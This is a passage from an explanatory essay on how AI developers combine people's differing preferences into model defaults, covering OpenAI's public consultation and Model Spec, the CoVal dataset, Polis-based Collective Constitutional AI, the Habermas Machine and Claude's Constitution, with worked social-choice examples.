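A more basic problem is that the weights reduce the influence of strong disagreements. Oh and colleagues do this because such disagreements may be mistakes or extreme views, and they want each country's model to keep what they call core global values. On the comparisons where a country's annotators disagreed with the smaller general model, the version that used weights without filtering sided with the annotators only 18% of the time, compared with 27% after ordinary training. The researchers regard a low figure as a possible sign of balance. But the main thing a reward model would need to learn about a group like C is its strong disagreement with the majority about violence, and this method would give those comparisons the least weight.

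## How have developers and public consultations set shared defaults?

Developers rarely name the rule they use to combine people's preferences, but it can usually be inferred from how they handle the data. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked members of the public how their models should behave, and researchers at Google DeepMind have built a system that drafts joint statements for people who disagree.

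### OpenAI's 2025 consultation

In 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people across 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, which skewed the panel. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best behaviour is a matter of opinion and ranked four responses to each. They could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI generated three of the responses to reflect different realistic views of the ideal answer and took the fourth from GPT-4o, so participants had more varied answers to choose from than annotators usually get.

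OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the company's Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

An average agreement of 80% can hide a group that disagrees completely. Suppose agreement means putting two responses in the same order, and the ranker orders the four war stories exactly as group A does.

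| Group | Share of users | Pairs on which it agrees with the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6 of 6 |
| B | 30% | 4 of 6 |
| C | 10% | 0 of 6 |
| Everyone | 100% | 80% on average |

OpenAI reported agreement for each section of the Spec, but not for groups of participants with similar views.

The researchers tried two ways of turning the rankings into changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that raised the ranker's agreement with participants. If every participant counts equally, this method follows the majority on as many pairs as possible. No ranking of the war stories can score above 80%, so this method would leave *p* on top. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported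 them. The researcher noticed some points the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

OpenAI then concentrated on preferences that people shared across the crowd and left disagreements to future research. Internal reviewers weighed each proposal against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants couldn't see in a single conversation, such as mass manipulation. The company adopted some changes, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible.

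In effect, OpenAI required broad consensus for any change, kept the existing Spec as the fallback, and gave itself a veto. This protects small groups from new defaults that have only majority support, but it doesn't help a group that dislikes the current default. If *p* were the current default for war stories, it would stay, as it would under a full veto.

In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final wording matched what they meant, and it listed legitimacy among the project's limitations. In 2026, OpenAI said that any employee can propose changes to the Spec and that people from many parts of the company approve the final text. Public feedback is one input alongside internal problems, policy changes and new products.

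### How CoVal combines people's criteria

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of what the same participants said they wanted from each response. After ranking the responses to a prompt, each participant saw six criteria that a response might meet and rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, averaging about 17 participants per prompt. If OpenAI had assigned people to prompts at random, a group that made up a tenth of the participants would be missing from about one prompt in six.

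The dataset comes in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict. To score a response, the researchers add up

(mean rating) × *n*^(1/4)

for every criterion the response meets, where *n* is the number of people who rated that criterion. They then divide the total by the highest achievable score.

Multiplying the mean rating by *n* would give the sum of everyone's ratings, which is size-weighting. Using the fourth root of *n* instead greatly reduces the advantage of having more raters. A criterion with a mean rating of 5 from 17 people adds about 10.2 points, barely more than the 10 points one person can add by writing a criterion and giving it the top rating. Under a plain sum, the criterion rated by 17 people would add 85 points.

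This is a degressive rule, even flatter than Penrose's square root, and splitting affects it in the same way. Seventeen people who all give the top rating to one shared criterion add about 20 points, but they can add 170 if each writes the same wish in different words.

The rule also helps people who write their own criteria more than it helps small groups as such. Suppose the company asks everyone to rate "leave out the violence", and A gives it −5, B gives it 0 and C gives it 10. When the groups are weighted by their true sizes, the mean is −2, so a story loses points for doing what C wants.

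CoVal-core keeps at most four criteria for each prompt. A language model and human reviewers merge similar criteria, then look for a compatible set with the highest average ratings. All four can reflect what the majority wants, and a criterion that conflicts with a more popular one drops out. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives in their pool. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included a request for relevant Islamic context and a request to avoid religious commentary unless asked. The core list includes neither, but it does include a request for simple analogies.

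To test CoVal's scores, the researchers had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. When comparing two responses, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores better matched the crowd's combined ranking, which the researchers built by averaging each response's position across participants, a method equivalent to the Borda rule. The full version of the scores put 75% of pairs in the same order as this ranking, and the core version 76%.

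The two versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, even though one gives lone dissenters a lot of weight and the other gives them hardly any. This is only weak evidence that the choice of rule matters little, because every response in the test was either the crowd's earlier favourite or a rewrite of it, which left groups with little to disagree about. Four stories as different as *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* would be a harder test.

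### One default or several?

OpenAI ended its report on the consultation by suggesting that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting different values. Its policies since then have allowed more variation in style than in substance. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI committed not to let localisation in ChatGPT override anything above the level of a guideline, except where local law requires it. The objective stance on moral and political questions is above that level.

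OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that a local version of ChatGPT made at a government's request may change the language or tone, but not the substance or the balance of facts. If the law forces the model to leave something out, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI was testing a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods.

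A question about taxes should therefore get much the same answer everywhere. The October Spec gave each position attention partly according to how widely people accept it. If that balance can't vary by country, a view that is common in one country and rare elsewhere presumably gets the same space in every country. This protects people who disagree with the majority in their own country, but it disadvantages groups that are a majority in one country and a small minority of the world's users.

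The October 2026 revision moved further away from fixed defaults on style. OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules so that style would follow users' preferences more closely, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the new text explains how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's idea of what a user wants. The revision also includes a new default of following relevant social norms. Mowshowitz found that the red-line principles, including the limit on localisation, stayed the same.

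A model that follows social norms by default still needs a rule for combining people's views. Norms are usually what most people in some community accept, so the model will tend to follow the majority of whichever community it treats as relevant. For the question about missing Friday prayers, that community could be the user's mosque, his profession or his country.

### Principles that both groups accept

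In the consultation behind *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 adults in the United States to vote on general principles instead of responses. They used Polis, an online platform that shows people short statements one at a time. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and could submit their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

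Polis forms groups from the votes alone, without using demographic labels. It treats each person's votes as a position in space, reduces that space to two dimensions, and looks for clusters of people who are close together. In this consultation it found two groups, which agreed on most of the statements. Polis scores a statement *s* by its *group-aware consensus*,

GAC(*s*) = product over all groups *g* of (1 + *A*(*g*, *s*)) / (2 + *N*(*g*, *s*)),

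where *A* is the number of people in the group who agreed with the statement and *N* is the number who voted on it. Each factor is roughly the fraction of the group that agreed. The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when few people have voted. The researchers used these scores to choose the principles in the new constitution.

The table shows how this differs from counting votes, with an invented example of a group of 900 people and a group of 100.

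| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | All voters agree | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.20 |
| Second | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

The second statement gets the higher score even though the first gets more votes. Multiplying the groups' rates of agreement is the same as using Nash welfare with equal weight for each group, so the group of 100 has as much influence as the group of 900.

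The score gives each group a soft veto. If nearly everyone in a group disagrees with a statement, its score is close to zero however popular it is elsewhere. But the group can't remove the statement, and its influence is weaker when few of its members have voted. If participants had spread their votes evenly, each statement would have received about 34, with three or four from a group that made up a tenth of the participants. When a group has only three voters on a statement and all of them disagree, the group's factor is 1/5, so the statement's score is a fifth of what it would be without that group.

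A small group also loses this protection if Polis doesn't identify it as a separate group. Suppose 90% of A and B agree with a statement, nobody in C does, and B is three times the size of C. With three groups and many votes, the score is close to zero. If Polis combines B and C, 67.5% of the combined group agrees and the score is about 0.61. Since Polis found only two groups among 1,000 Americans, a tenth of them could have shared an unusual view without being able to veto a statement.

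Bachmann and colleagues criticise the process because it offers no formal guarantees and doesn't draw on established results in social choice. They would treat the choice of a constitution as multi-winner voting, with the principles as candidates. Under a proportional rule, a group with a tenth of the voters and the same favourite principles could secure 5 of the 50 places. The Polis score helps such a group keep principles out, but gives it no way to put in one that the other group rejects. It also doesn't guarantee the group a specific amount of blocking power, whereas the proportional veto core does. However, a constitution that gives every group a share of the principles could contain contradictions, which the model would have to resolve.

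The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written, and put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The researchers trained one model on each. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, people found them equally helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including age, religion and disability. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused.

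These results are encouraging for public consultation, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the Polis score, because the two constitutions differed both in who wrote them and in how the writers reached agreement. The researchers could have isolated the score's effect by training a third model on principles chosen by simple majority from the same votes. Helpfulness ratings from people in general also can't show whether the smaller opinion group preferred the model that its votes had shaped.

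### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements that a group can endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach legitimate agreement through free and open discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Like the earlier system by Bakker and colleagues, it drafts statements from the members' written opinions. It then predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these rankings to choose one. The main addition is a round of criticism in which members critique the chosen statement, the language model drafts revisions that take the critiques into account, and the selection process runs again.

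The vote uses the Schulze method, which picks a Condorcet winner (a draft that beats every other draft head-to-head) when there is one. The formal rule therefore doesn't protect a minority. In a group of five, three people with the same favourite draft can decide the result, however much the other two dislike it.

Tessler and colleagues converted the texts into numerical representations of their meaning to estimate how much each person's words had influenced a statement. The statements reflected the majority's position, but minority critiques influenced the revised versions more than the minority's size would suggest. This is probably because people who already agree with a statement have little to criticise, so most of the new information in the critiques comes from those who disagree.

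More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments, and they preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were less divided after the process than before. The method seems better suited to an answer about taxes than to the war story, because an answer about taxes can include a minority's objection without dropping the majority's view.

It would also be impractical to run for every answer, so a company would more likely use it with a panel to write guidelines. Small panels often leave out small groups. If the company chose five users at random, there would be a 59% chance that none came from group C, in which case nobody would write C's critique.

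### Acting acceptably to people who disagree

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and behaviour it wants Claude to have. The company wrote the document itself and didn't choose its principles by public vote. In a passage on pluralism, Anthropic asks Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that a very wide variety of stakeholders could reasonably accept, and to take seriously the perspective of those who would object. It adds that this doesn't mean being bland, pleasing everyone or refusing to take positions. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and generally keep its opinions to itself, but it should state clear facts plainly even when some people don't welcome them.

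In effect, this gives a veto to anyone with a reasonable objection. It resembles the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A "wide variety" of stakeholders means different kinds of people, regardless of how many there are of each, so C's objection to graphic violence could count as much as A's objection to a war story with no fighting. That would probably rule out *p* and *s*, and leave *q* and *r*. Claude has to judge which objections are reasonable when it answers. Nobody votes on this, and users have no count or score to check Claude's judgement against.

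For requests that some people might misuse, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the policy that is best overall. This is close to weighting groups by both their size and how much is at stake for them, because it adds up the benefits and harms to the senders and to anyone their actions might hurt. Claude can also refuse a request that only one sender in a million would misuse, if the possible harm is great enough.

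In the war story, this second test would lead Claude to choose *p*, as size-weighting does, but *p* would probably fail the test of reasonable acceptance. The constitution has no formula for choosing between the two tests, since Anthropic generally prefers to rely on Claude's judgement instead of strict rules.

### The missing comparison

Nobody in these cases applied several aggregation rules to the same preferences and measured how each group fared under each rule. Hitzig and colleagues came closest. They scored the same responses in two ways, but they reported how well the scores predicted participants' choices overall. Anthropic compared constitutions by different authors, and Tessler and colleagues compared a machine mediator with human ones.

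Researchers could do part of this work with the raw ratings behind CoVal-full, which OpenAI has released. They could group participants with similar ratings and work out which response would win under size-weighting, Nash welfare and maximin. They would then need to ask members of each group how well the winning responses served them. Returning to the original participants is feasible, since 685 of them came back for CoVal's second study. The main obstacle is that each prompt has few participants. Among 17 people, a group that makes up a tenth of the population would have only one or two members.
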